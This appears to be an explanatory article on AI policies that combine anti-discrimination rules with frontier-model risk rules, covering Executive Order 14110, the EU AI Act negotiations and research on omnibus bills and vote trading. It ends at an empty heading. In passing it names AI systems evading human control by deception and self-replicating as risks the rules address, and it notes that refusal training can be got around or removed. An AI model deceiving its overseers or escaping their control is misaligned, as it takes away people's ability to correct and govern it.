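# AI policies that combine civil-rights protections with frontier-risk rules

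## The two agendas and the reasons for combining or separating them

Rules for artificial intelligence (AI) have two main aims. Some protect people from discrimination, privacy violations and unfair decisions by AI systems already in use. Others try to prevent severe or large-scale harm from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or a loss of human control. Since 2021, several governments have put both aims into a single document. Examples include President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 and the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. Other governments have followed, and some have since separated the aims and legislated on only one.

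Civil-rights provisions are rules against discrimination, privacy violations and unfair automated decisions. EU lawyers use the term "fundamental rights" for much the same thing. Frontier-risk provisions address severe harm from the most advanced models at any given time, which the industry calls "frontier" models. A combined instrument is a law, order, guidance document or code that contains both kinds of provision. Even people who want both disagree about whether they belong in one text.

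### How the two kinds of provision differ

Suppose an employer buys software to sort job applications. The software learned from past hiring decisions, and it rejects Black applicants more often than white applicants with similar records, perhaps because it relies on postcodes or college names that correlate with race. A civil-rights provision might require the employer to compare results by group, tell applicants that software ranked them, and let a person review a rejection.

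A general-purpose chatbot could help a user with little training design a dangerous pathogen. A frontier-risk provision might require the company that trained the model to test for that ability before release, report the results to a government, and protect the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model.

The hiring rule regulates a particular use of AI, so the same techniques wouldn't need to be checked for employment bias if they were used to sort photographs. The pathogen rule regulates the model itself, whatever its buyers intend to do with it, because every product that runs on the model has the dangerous ability.

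That difference largely settles who has to comply. In AI law a deployer is an organisation that puts a system to work, and a developer is the company that builds it. The employer is a deployer, and it knows things the software's maker may not, such as who applied and who got the job. A rule for deployers would do little about the pathogen, since the person to worry about has no intention of obeying it. The developer can test the model, train it to refuse, or hold it back. (The line isn't perfectly clean. Many civil-rights provisions bind the developer of a hiring tool as well, and a hiring tool may run on a general-purpose model.)

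The two agendas also rely on different kinds of evidence. Suppose the hiring software advances 100 of 200 white applicants and 60 of 200 Black applicants. The pass rates are 50 and 30 percent, a ratio of 0.6, which is well under the four-fifths threshold that US agencies adopted in 1978 as a warning sign of discrimination. An auditor with the employer's records can calculate this ratio, and a rejected applicant can use it in court. There are no comparable figures for pandemics started with a chatbot's help, which frontier-risk rules aim to prevent. Evaluators instead ask a model questions that stump virologists, or compare how far novices get with and without the model. These tests measure abilities, but estimating how much those abilities add to the danger of an actual attack requires judgement, and experts' judgements vary widely.

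Civil-rights organisations, trade unions, and consumer and privacy groups usually lead campaigns for civil-rights provisions. AI safety researchers, specialists in biosecurity and national security, and some AI developers usually support frontier-risk provisions. Many people support both, but an alliance is not guaranteed, because some civil-rights advocates regard talk of catastrophe as a distraction from harm that is already happening, and some safety researchers think bias rules miss the larger danger.

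### Training-compute thresholds

A regulator that wants to bind only the most capable models needs a way to identify them, preferably before they are built. Regulators commonly use a training-compute threshold, which is a number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) above which the law presumes that a model needs extra oversight. The AI Act sets this threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

Engineers use a rule of thumb to estimate the number of operations needed to train a language model. They multiply the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold of 10^25. Halving the parameters to 100 billion would reduce the total to about 6 × 10^24, below the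 threshold.

Compute thresholds are attractive because a company can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, while nobody can measure the model's abilities until it exists. But compute is only a proxy for ability. Better methods get the same ability from fewer operations, and a small specialised model trained on biological data may be more dangerous than a large model trained on novels. For civil-rights provisions, the amount of compute is close to irrelevant, because an office computer can train a résumé sorter that discriminates.

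### The instruments and how easily each is undone

A voluntary code is the least binding of the common AI policy instruments. It applies only to companies that sign it, and they can leave, although a code gains force when a regulator accepts compliance with it as evidence of compliance with a law. Agency guidance tells officials how to apply a law or run a programme, and the office that issued it can replace it with another memorandum. An executive order is a US president's written direction to federal agencies. A president can issue one without a vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it the same way, though new presidents leave many old orders in place.

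Statutes last longer because they are hard to repeal. A US federal statute has to pass both chambers of Congress, usually with 60 of 100 senators willing to end debate, and then needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Repeal requires the same steps. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, and repealing it takes a new proposal from the European Commission (the EU's executive) and the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. Legislators can still weaken either kind of law gradually by postponing its deadlines or underfunding the agency that enforces it, and courts can strike down parts of it.

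### Claims for and against combining

The best-known argument for combining the two agendas is that a combined bill can pass when neither half would pass alone. For example, a legislature might have three equal blocs, with two needed to pass a bill. Bloc A values the civil-rights half at +3 and the frontier-risk half at −1, bloc B has the reverse preferences, and bloc C values both at −1. Each half alone loses two to one, but the package is worth +2 to both A and B, so it passes. If combined policies pass this way, stand-alone versions of each half should have failed or had too few backers to be attempted, and the winning majority should include members who wanted only one half.

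Another argument for combining the two agendas concerns how the rules are carried out once they pass. One office can hire the engineers, collect the companies' reports and develop the tests that both sets of rules need. Evidence for this would be staff or methods brought in for one set of rules and later used for the other.

Combining the two agendas might also protect both from repeal. A politician willing to repeal reporting rules for AI companies may not want to explain a vote against fair hiring, or the other way round. Opponents would then either remove the unpopular half by amendment and keep the rest, or repeal the whole law and feel obliged to promise a replacement for the popular half.

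The case against combining uses the same arithmetic with different numbers. If all three blocs value the frontier-risk half at +1, it would pass unanimously on its own. But if B and C value the civil-rights half at −3, the package is worth −2 to each of them, and it fails. If the values of the two halves were switched, combining them would block the civil-rights half instead. So packaging helps when enough members want their own half more than they dislike the other, and hurts when the dislike is stronger. The sign of harm would be that opponents complain about one half and bring down both, while similar stand-alone rules on the other subject survive in the same country. The comparison with stand-alone rules is important because a new government may cancel its predecessor's policies whatever they contain.

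Critics also worry that officials who spend a year on model testing may have little time left for hiring tools. Late guidance, vague text and unfilled posts in one half of a policy while the other moves ahead would fit this claim. Negotiators may also make concessions on one half to win gains in the other. Two changes in the same week aren't enough to establish such a trade. Stronger evidence would be drafts that loosen one half as they tighten the other, along with participants who describe the two changes as a bargain.

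Several of these claims can be true of the same policy. For example, a policy may pass only because it includes both civil-rights protections and frontier-risk rules, and then be undone after an election because of one of them.

### What research on omnibus bills has found

Political scientists have long studied omnibus bills, which resemble combined AI policies in that they join measures from separate policy areas. In *Hitching a Ride*, Krutz (2001) identified 242 in the US Congress between 1949 and 1994, using minimum standards for length and number of policy areas. Such a bill typically attaches many other measures to a core that Congress feels it must pass, often the budget. Over 98 percent became law, but that figure overstates how much bundling helps measures pass, because party leaders assemble the packages and leave out whatever they expect would sink them.

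Krutz found that opposition in Congress or from the president made a bill more likely to be attached to an omnibus bill. He studied 3,190 bills that Congress seriously considered from 1979 to 1994, of which leaders attached 511, or 16 percent. He used a logit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, to separate the influences on attachment. For a bill with an even chance of attachment, opposition inside Congress raised the chance by 30 percentage points and opposition from the president raised it by 39. The model's effects are largest at even odds and smaller for bills with long odds. His example is the Small Business Administration, a federal agency that President Ronald Reagan wanted to abolish. Reagan promised to veto its renewal in the mid-1980s, so congressional leaders put the renewal into a package with things he wanted, and he signed it.

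The findings so far support the argument about votes, but the strongest effect in Krutz's model counts against it in the case of AI. A bill one standard deviation more prominent than average, measured by the space it got in an annual record of Congress, was 44 percentage points less likely to be attached to a package. Krutz reasons that members want to deal with large changes in the open, and that leaders who hide such changes in a package risk a revolt. Both halves of a combined AI law are likely to be prominent. Only 2 of the 511 attachments concerned civil rights and minority issues, compared with 66 for health care, although Congress may have considered few civil-rights bills in those years. Krutz says health bills were attached so often because 22 committees had a claim on the subject and packages offered a way around their disputes. AI policy is similar in that many committees can claim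 it.

Krutz also compared 23 two-year Congresses and found that those that relied more on omnibus bills passed more major laws, after controlling for budget deficits, divided party control and the timing of presidential terms. It would be a mistake to rely heavily on this finding.

With only 23 cases, one or two unusual Congresses could account for the result. Some of the major laws counted were also omnibus bills or parts of them.

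Reynolds and Hanson (2023), in *Just How Unorthodox?*, interviewed ten people with experience of negotiating congressional spending packages, most of them congressional staff, and used plagiarism software to help trace 235 non-spending measures added to the packages of 2007 to 2016. Negotiators from both parties in both chambers had to sign off, so each had a veto. One committee aide said that each of the four sides names a "must have", often a partisan one, as its condition for joining, and that they then haggle over smaller items. Items that would lose the package votes tend not to get in. In Congress, then, opposition to one half of a combined bill will often lead to that half being left out, which final votes alone don't show. How often this happens is unknown, because no list exists of the bills that leaders turned away.

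Reynolds and Hanson also found that add-ons got fewer hearings and committee votes than the important laws of the same years, though committee staff said they vet the text in private. This partly supports the worry about attention, since a provision can become law this way without much public scrutiny of its drafting.

### Vote trading

Members who vote for a package because they want one half, despite disliking the other, are also implicitly trading votes. In *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, Casella and Macé (2020) review the theory and conclude that vote trading makes people better off only under strong and restrictive assumptions.

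A classic example from a 1973 article by William Riker and Steven Brams shows how vote trades that benefit both traders can still leave everyone worse off. Three voters face six proposals, all of which would pass by majority vote and leave each voter with a total value of 2. Two voters then make a trade in which each agrees to vote against a proposal they mildly like in return for the other's vote against one they strongly dislike. Both proposals fail, each trader gains 2, and the third voter loses 6. The other two pairs then make similar trades, until all six proposals have failed. Each voter has gained 2 twice and lost 6 once, so everyone's total has fallen from 2 to 0. The third voter's loss matters for AI policy because two negotiators can strike a bargain that suits them both while the people who depended on the abandoned provision have no say.

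Legislators rarely announce vote trades, so researchers infer them from voting patterns. *The Effects of Logrolling on Congressional Voting* (Stratmann 1992) found signs of trading coalitions on some votes and none on others. *Logrolling in the U.S. Congress* (Stratmann 1995) examined votes on subsidies for urban, labor and farm interests. It found that agreements were widespread and changed many Democrats' votes. A later working paper, *Logrolling in Congress*, used friendships from school years to look for trades across five Congresses. Members with these ties tended to vote together, depending on how much a bill mattered to their own agendas. The trading did not seem to make them more effective legislators, but it strongly predicted promotion to leadership, which suggests that trading votes can help legislators' careers more than their policy goals.

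The US farm bill, a familiar example of combining two unlike agendas, passes because urban members vote for its food aid and rural members for its farm subsidies. Andrew Moylan, in R Street's *Amendments would take food-stamp funding out of farm bill*, complained that both halves therefore escape reform. R Street, a think tank, wanted them separated, so this is an advocate's reading. Still, supporters of combining the two AI agendas hope for the same effect that Moylan objects to.

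### How far the findings carry over

Most omnibus bills combine many small items with legislation Congress must pass. A combined AI law has two large parts, civil-rights protections and frontier-risk rules, and usually no must-pass core, so research on omnibus bills applies only loosely, even to US statutes. The studies also mostly follow bills only until enactment, and they provide little evidence on whether one office can serve both agendas.

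The evidence on omnibus bills applies less well to executive orders. Krutz compared 87 omnibus bills with 263 other major bills and judged that Congress had the upper hand over the president in 21 percent of the omnibus bills, against 10 percent of the others. Packages give Congress leverage because the president must sign everything or nothing, but a president writing an executive order faces no such choice. Civil-rights groups and safety researchers may both welcome a combined order, and their support may make agencies more willing to carry it out, but neither group has a vote on whether the president issues it or a successor revokes it. A wide coalition therefore doesn't protect an order the way it protects a statute, which takes a majority to repeal.

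EU law comes closer, since legislators there have to assemble majorities. In *Package Deals in EU Legislative Politics*, Kardasheva (2013) examined 1,465 proposals completed between May 1999 and April 2007 and found that deals between the Parliament and the Council depended on how much money a proposal distributed and how urgent it was. Governments kept control of spending and got their laws on time, while the Parliament gained influence over expensive policies. Her doctoral thesis, *Legislative package deals in EU decision-making* (Kardasheva, 2009), had found that the Council's impatience strengthened the Parliament's bargaining position under the procedure in which both must agree, which was later used to pass the AI Act. AI rules distribute little public money, so urgency is more likely than spending to prompt a deal, most likely in the weeks before a deadline.

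Voting rules also matter. In *Institutional Arrangements and Logrolling*, Aksoy (2012) found that positions in EU negotiations shift more often under majority rule than under unanimity, and the Council decided on the AI Act by a qualified majority. Such shifts can be hard to trace to a bargain. In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Kardasheva (2013) described EU package lawmaking as less transparent and often frantic.

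## Executive Order 14110, October 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, without needing a vote in Congress. The order covered both discrimination and the most capable AI models, although officials could have written a separate order on each. Over the previous year, the White House had handled the two subjects separately, first in a statement of principles about people's rights and then through a set of promises from AI companies.

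### The Blueprint and the company commitments

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022), lists five protections: safe and effective systems, no discrimination by algorithms, control over personal data, notice and explanation when software affects someone, and access to a person who can fix mistakes. Its examples are everyday ones, such as tools that watched workers or falsely accused students of cheating. It does not mention weapons or loss of human control over AI.

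The Blueprint was not legally binding. Officials expected federal agencies to put it into practice using their existing powers, and the White House announced a list of agency actions the day it released the Blueprint. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for instance, had confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when they rely on a model too complex to interpret. Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint* argued that legislation might be the only way to give the protections lasting effect. It also called the exclusion of law enforcement perhaps the Blueprint's greatest limitation.

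Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made their promises in July 2023. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the announcement explicitly targeted frontier models. In the text published in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, promises about particular models cover only those more powerful than any then on the market. Eight more companies signed in September, and the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Under the July wording, a company whose models were less powerful than the leaders' might have had no models to test.

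Signatories agreed to test new models for five kinds of danger: help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons; hacking; tool use, including control of physical systems; self-replication; and societal risks such as bias and discrimination. They also agreed to protect unreleased weights and to publish reports that discussed fairness. The commitments already combined civil-rights and frontier-risk concerns, but unevenly, since the bias tests applied only to a handful of very large models and would have missed most hiring software.

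The companies faced no penalty for breaking their commitments. According to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wrote in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the commitments had to lead to binding regulation.

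Later evidence supports the worry about accountability. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues) scored 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in 2024, on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using what each company had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 54 percent overall but 17 percent for the security of model weights, on which 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security that they preferred not to describe in public, but outsiders could not check.

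At the signing ceremony, Vice President Kamala Harris described the Blueprint and the commitments as one continuous effort, in which the White House first set out principles and then got companies to commit to them. Her account overstates the continuity, because the companies' promises about weapons and self-replication had no counterpart among the Blueprint's five protections.

### What developers of frontier models had to report

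The order's full text, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), puts the frontier-risk provisions in section 4. They rest on a new legal category, the dual-use foundation model. Such a model has broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters, and uses in many settings. It also performs well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples:

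- making it much easier for non-experts to build, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- powerful cyberattacks, through automatic discovery and exploitation of software flaws
- evading human control by deception

A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses. Otherwise, a company could have kept its model out of the category by training it to refuse dangerous requests, even though users can sometimes get around such training, or remove it if they have the model's weights.

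Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require reports from companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models or showing an intent to do so. The companies had to describe their current and planned training runs and how they protected them from attack. They also had to report who owned and held the weights and how they secured them. (These were the same security measures that Wang and colleagues later found so hard to verify from public sources.)

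Companies also had to hand over results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, had 270 days to write guidelines for these tests. Until then, a company had to report results only if it had run tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, or self-replication. The list closely follows the July commitments but leaves out bias and discrimination.

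The order doesn't explain the omission, but the reason may be legal. The reporting duty relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. In *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, Biden (2023) compared this use of the law to wartime mobilisation and the development of COVID vaccines. Lawyers would have found a demand for data on bias harder to defend under that law than one for data on bioweapons.

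The order paired this ability-based definition with training-compute thresholds. Commerce was to set the technical conditions for reporting after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence. Until it did, reporting applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA.

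The general threshold is ten times the AI Act's and a thousand times the biological threshold. By the six-operations rule of thumb, a model with 5 billion parameters would cross the biological threshold after training on 4 trillion tokens of sequence data. Such a model would be too small, and probably too specialised, to count as a dual-use foundation model, but its developer would apparently still have had to report because the interim rule covered "any model" above the thresholds.

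Owners of large computing clusters also had to report to the government, whether or not they trained models. They had to disclose the location and total computing power of any cluster that was in a single data centre, had very fast internal connections and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. At a more realistic 40 percent of full speed, it would take about a month. From the reports, the government could therefore see who was able to train a covered model before anyone started.

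The order's provisions on foreign cloud customers relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets presidents regulate foreign transactions during a declared emergency. Commerce had 90 days to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreigners who used their machines to train large models. It had 180 days to propose rules requiring foreign resellers to verify their customers' identities. Neither proposal would be binding until Commerce issued a final rule.

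Executive Order 14110 required companies to give the government information, but it set no safety standard that a model had to meet and gave no official the power to stop a release. Other laws determined what officials could do after reading an alarming report. The order was therefore weaker than Biden's description of it. He had said that companies would have to "prove" their most powerful systems safe before allowing people to use them.

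Most of section 4 assigned tasks to agencies. The Department of Energy had 270 days to develop tests for nuclear, biological and other threats, and the Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to report on weapons risks and recommend ways to oversee models. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy also had 180 days to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Agencies that fund life-science research had another 180 days to require grant recipients to buy from suppliers that followed the framework.

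### What agencies had to do about civil rights

Section 7 covers civil rights. Section 8 sets related duties on health, and section 10 on the government's own use of AI. Agencies had to act under existing laws and powers.

| Area | Who had to do what | Authority | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division convenes the heads of federal civil-rights offices | Existing civil-rights laws and earlier executive orders | 28 January 2024 |
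| Criminal justice | The Attorney General reports on AI in sentencing, bail, parole, policing and prisons, and recommends safeguards | The president's authority over the department | 29 October 2024 |
| Public benefits | The health department publishes a plan, and the agriculture department guidance, on automated systems in state and local benefit programmes | The departments' authority over those programmes | 27 April 2024 |
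| Hiring | The Labor Department publishes guidance for federal contractors | Existing rules against discrimination by contractors | 29 October 2024 |
| Housing | The housing department issues guidance on tenant screening and online advertising | Fair Housing Act and consumer credit laws | 27 April 2024 |
| Health | The health department considers steps to help care providers that receive federal money follow anti-discrimination law | Conditions on federal health funding | 27 April 2024 |
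| Health | The same department sets up a programme to record clinical errors involving AI, including harm from bias | Its existing powers, working with voluntary patient-safety organisations | 29 October 2024 |
| Federal agencies' own AI | The White House budget office issues guidance with minimum safeguards | The office's authority over agencies | 28 March 2024 |

In housing, for example, the Fair Housing Act has prohibited discrimination by landlords since 1968. Agencies could issue guidance warning landlords that screening software may violate the Act by relying on criminal or eviction records, but the guidance could not create a new offence. A landlord who ignored it would be liable only if the software also broke the Act. The order gave rejected tenants no new right to sue, because its final section rules out such rights.

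The health department's plan for public benefits had to address notice to applicants, regular checks for unjust denials, and appeals to human reviewers, all of which correspond to protections in the Blueprint. States and local governments run many benefit programmes, so their officials would have to carry out most of the plan.

The order set no deadlines for some important regulators because its definition of "agency" excludes independent regulatory agencies, which Congress has given some independence from the White House. Biden therefore "encouraged" the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency to consider making the companies they oversee check lending models for bias. He gave similar encouragement to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. This encouragement was easy to mistake for an order, and *What's in Biden's Executive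 Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) described the commission as under instruction.

The firmest civil-rights provision was the budget office's guidance, which had to set minimum practices for government AI that affected people's rights or safety. These included checks for discrimination, notice to the people affected, and human review of adverse decisions. According to the White House text, the practices came from the Blueprint and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide. Agencies would have to follow them, except in national security systems.

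### Why only frontier developers got new duties

Only the order's frontier-risk provisions, not its civil-rights provisions, required a department to put new duties on private AI companies by a set date. Those requirements appear in a few paragraphs of section 4.2. The rest of section 4, like the civil-rights provisions, consists largely of instructions to officials. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, accordingly classifies the whole order as applying mainly to government.

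One explanation is that the White House cared more about catastrophe than about discrimination. Another is that Biden used whatever legal powers he had. Civil-rights statutes already bound employers, landlords and lenders, and a president can't rewrite a statute by order. No statute dealt with dangerous AI models, but the Defense Production Act gave him a way to demand information about them.

The legal explanation fits most of the text. The president had direct control over agencies' own use of AI, and there he required civil-rights safeguards within 150 days, sooner than NIST's red-teaming guidelines were due. He only encouraged action from regulators he couldn't readily command.

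Because the Justice Department answers to the president, Biden could have limited federal police use of AI in the order itself, but he asked for a report within a year instead. Section 7.2 also told agencies to prevent discrimination in federal benefits and programmes, but it exempted their civil and criminal enforcement powers. The lack of limits on police use therefore looks deliberate, though the budget office could still cover federal police in its guidance.

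### What connected the two halves

The order opens with eight principles, including safety and security, civil rights, privacy and support for workers. Agencies had to follow all of them, "as appropriate", when carrying out any part of the order. A civil-rights office could cite the principles in a dispute with the Commerce Department, but they included no rule for resolving conflicts between them.

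The order's civil-rights and frontier-risk halves also shared definitions. Its general definition of red-teaming includes tests for discriminatory outputs, so NIST could have included bias in its testing guidelines even though the interim list had left it out. But section 7, which covers civil rights, used neither the definition of a dual-use foundation model nor the compute thresholds.

A new White House AI Council was to coordinate the work. The president's deputy chief of staff for policy chaired it, and its 28 other named members included the Attorney General, the housing secretary and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. NIST had work from both halves of the order. It had to write the red-teaming guidelines, help agencies apply the minimum safeguards, and produce guidelines on a mathematical method of protecting privacy. The order also began a government-wide effort to hire AI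 specialists. These arrangements were a fair test of the argument for shared expertise. They also tested the opposing worry about overstretched staff, because the order promised no new money and many deadlines fell within nine months.

Neither half depended legally on the other. A later president could have deleted the reporting duty and kept section 7, or the reverse, with little redrafting. (President Donald Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, as a note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records.)

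### Reactions in October and November 2023

Several groups that worked on present-day harm from AI welcomed the combination. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the technology's social effects, praised the order's attention to labour, civil rights, privacy and competition. She said nobody can deal with AI's future risks "without adequately dealing with the present". She also wanted strong enforcement and warned against letting industry lead the discussion. Her statement is evidence that such groups don't always see frontier rules as a distraction, though this order was easier for them to welcome because it included protections they had asked for.

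Digital-rights campaigners objected most sharply to the order's treatment of policing. Caitlin Seeley George of Fight for the Future told Common Dreams, a progressive news site, that the order was a positive step but had a "gaping hole" on law enforcement. She cited predictive policing, pre-trial risk assessments and facial recognition, and said that police AI systems produce discriminatory outcomes, particularly for Black people. She also worried that agencies would do the bare minimum. The order's text supports both criticisms, since the criminal justice section required only meetings, training and reports, and many of the other civil-rights duties ended with a guidance document.

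Charlton McIlwain, a professor at New York University, wrote in New America's *Public Interest Technologists React to Executive Order on AI* (2023) that the mandates to investigate and prosecute gave the order some enforcement power. But he thought it emphasized civil rights and gave too little attention to equity, a word it used without defining. To him, equity meant not only reducing harm but also giving the people who had borne the worst of past discrimination the power to design future systems. In the same collection, Beth Simone Noveck of Northeastern University asked whether the government was so focused on risks that it was neglecting the good AI could do.

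In Mahoning Matters' *‘Ambitious’ plan to regulate AI is unveiled by Biden*, Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said the order was trying to "play to both sides of this coin". She meant protecting people from AI's harms and risks while promoting innovation, not combining civil rights with frontier risk. She added that carrying out the whole agenda would be a stretch without dedicated funding from Congress.

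The frontier rules required fairly little of the leading companies, which had already promised many of the same tests in July. OpenAI had presented those promises as a contribution to the debate over laws for highly capable systems. At the signing, Biden thanked the AI companies present and called them "incredibly responsible". Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours wider use of AI, told Mahoning Matters that the government's unified stance would help keep other regions from taking the lead on technology policy.

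Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, thought much of the order uncontroversial in theory, but he worried that agencies would read it as permission to regulate aggressively in ways Congress had not authorised. He also complained that "dystopian narratives" had driven AI policy, and he preferred to fix problems one at a time as they appeared. His complaint about dystopian narratives applies most naturally to the order's frontier-risk rules, while his worry about agency power also covers its civil-rights protections. His objections therefore give little support to the theory that critics opposed one half of the order because they disliked the other.

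Writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, two of its staff members came closest to judging the order as a whole. They described what it offered people worried about catastrophe, people concerned with practical problems such as housing bias, national security hawks and AI optimists. They reported that some critics thought it might satisfy none of these groups. They also noted that Biden had said Congress still needed to act, but they considered legislation unlikely with Congress divided and the 2024 elections approaching.

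## How the EU AI Act came to contain both, 2021 to 2024

When President Biden signed his order in October 2023, European legislators were in the last weeks of negotiating an AI statute that the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. They had more freedom than Biden because a legislature can create new duties for employers, police forces and AI developers without relying on an existing law. But they needed enough votes to pass the statute in both the Parliament and the Council.

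The Commission's proposal had no rules for the most capable models. Legislators added them partway through, and in November 2023 a dispute over those rules threatened to hold up the whole law.

### The 2021 proposal

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) recounts that the proposal sorted AI systems by their use, with separate rules for unacceptable, high and limited risks. A 2021 presentation in the archive of the Council of the EU lists four practices that the proposal would have banned: harmful subliminal manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, and police use of "real-time" remote biometric identification (such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a database) in public places. The presentation calls the list "deliberately narrow" and describes every ban except the one on police identification as absolute.

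The Commission borrowed from EU product-safety law to regulate high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Before selling a toy or a lift, its maker has to check that it meets legal requirements and attach a CE mark to show that it does. The proposal required much the same of companies that sold hiring software, and the requirements included protecting fundamental rights.

This approach depends on knowing what a system is for. A general-purpose model can write poems, rank job applicants or answer questions about chemistry, so a law that sorts systems by intended use has no obvious place for it. Gil Gasiola (2025) writes in *The GPAI Code of Practice* that the original proposal did not specifically address such models. Legislators added duties for them because the models were attracting so much attention and the proposed rules for systems did not adequately cover their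 risks.

The Council adopted its position in December 2022, less than a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Council's text applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses, and left the details to the Commission. The Parliament's version of June 2023 went further, requiring developers of "foundation models", its term for large general-purpose models, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law.

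Neither version singled out the most capable models. Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, then worked on a graduated approach that put heavier duties on models that could have a larger impact. The Parliament's model rules already covered fundamental rights before negotiators created a separate tier for frontier models.

### The objection from France, Germany and Italy

On 18 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they wanted a code of conduct instead, with sanctions only after repeated breaches. Developers would publish technical information about each model, including its intended uses and the results of bias studies. The French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha were developing such models and had lobbied for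 lighter rules.

The paper also argued from principle, describing the AI Act as a law on how people apply AI, "not the technology as such" (quoted by TechInformed). That was a fair description of the 2021 proposal, but the argument is weaker for biological weapons, because rules on use won't stop someone planning an attack.

France, Germany and Italy needed only one more government to block the Act. Under the Council's qualified-majority rule, a group of at least four governments representing more than 35 percent of the EU's population can block a law, and these three represented about 47 percent.

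Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat and one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, had said on 15 November that leaving foundation models out of the text and regulating them later might break the deadlock, but that he did not want this outcome. Data Protection Report's *The EU's AI Act* (2023) describes doubts that negotiators would finish before Spain's term ended in December, or even before the European elections of June 2024. A new Parliament and Commission might have had different priorities.

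For those weeks, the model rules endangered the civil-rights provisions, which might have been ready sooner without them. Exceptions for police and national security were another obstacle. EPIC's *EU Lawmakers Clinch Deal on Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023) lists them as one of two issues that stalled the final month of talks. EPIC, a privacy group based in Washington, had campaigned on AI surveillance.

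### The December negotiations

Negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission meet in sessions called trilogues to agree on a single text. Foundation models and police use of AI had been on the agenda together since at least October 2023, when a Council note listed them as the two topics needing high-level political guidance. The final trilogue began on 6 December and took more than 30 hours over three days.

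Negotiators apparently settled the model rules after their first sitting, Henning reported in *The Member States' Wish List* for the German news site netzpolitik.org. All developers of general-purpose models would have duties, and developers of the most capable models would have further duties on safety and security. The result partly reflected the paper from France, Germany and Italy, since companies could use a code of practice to show that they complied. But the duties themselves would be law, and the Commission could fine companies that broke them.

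The argument over bans and police exemptions took longer. Henning published a text that the Council had presented during the talks, so readers can compare the Council's demands with the law that passed. The Parliament's demands in the table come from his article and from *What's not in the EU AI Act deal* by the digital-rights group Access Now.

| Practice | Parliament's demand | Council's text during the talks | Adopted law |
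|---|---|---|---|
| Live biometric identification by police in public | A ban | Allowed for three purposes, with a judge's approval; 48 hours to request it in an emergency | Allowed for three purposes, with approval from a judge or an independent authority; 24 hours to request it in an emergency |
| Biometric searches of stored video | Approval by a judge | Police notify the authorities | Approval from a court or administrative authority to search for a suspect or convicted person, except when first identifying a suspect |
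| Using biometric data to infer race, politics, religion or sexual orientation | A ban, unless the person consents | Allowed if the trait is directly linked to a specific crime or threat | A ban, with an exception covering some police work |
| Emotion recognition | A nearly complete ban | A ban only at work and in education | A ban only at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions |

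The Council got most of what it wanted on live identification and emotion recognition. The Parliament won more on stored video and on inferring sensitive traits. It also got some of what it wanted on predictive policing. The Council's text would have banned police from opening an investigation into someone solely because of an AI prediction, while the adopted law bans the prediction itself if it relies only on profiling or personality traits.

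### Did negotiators trade police powers for model rules?

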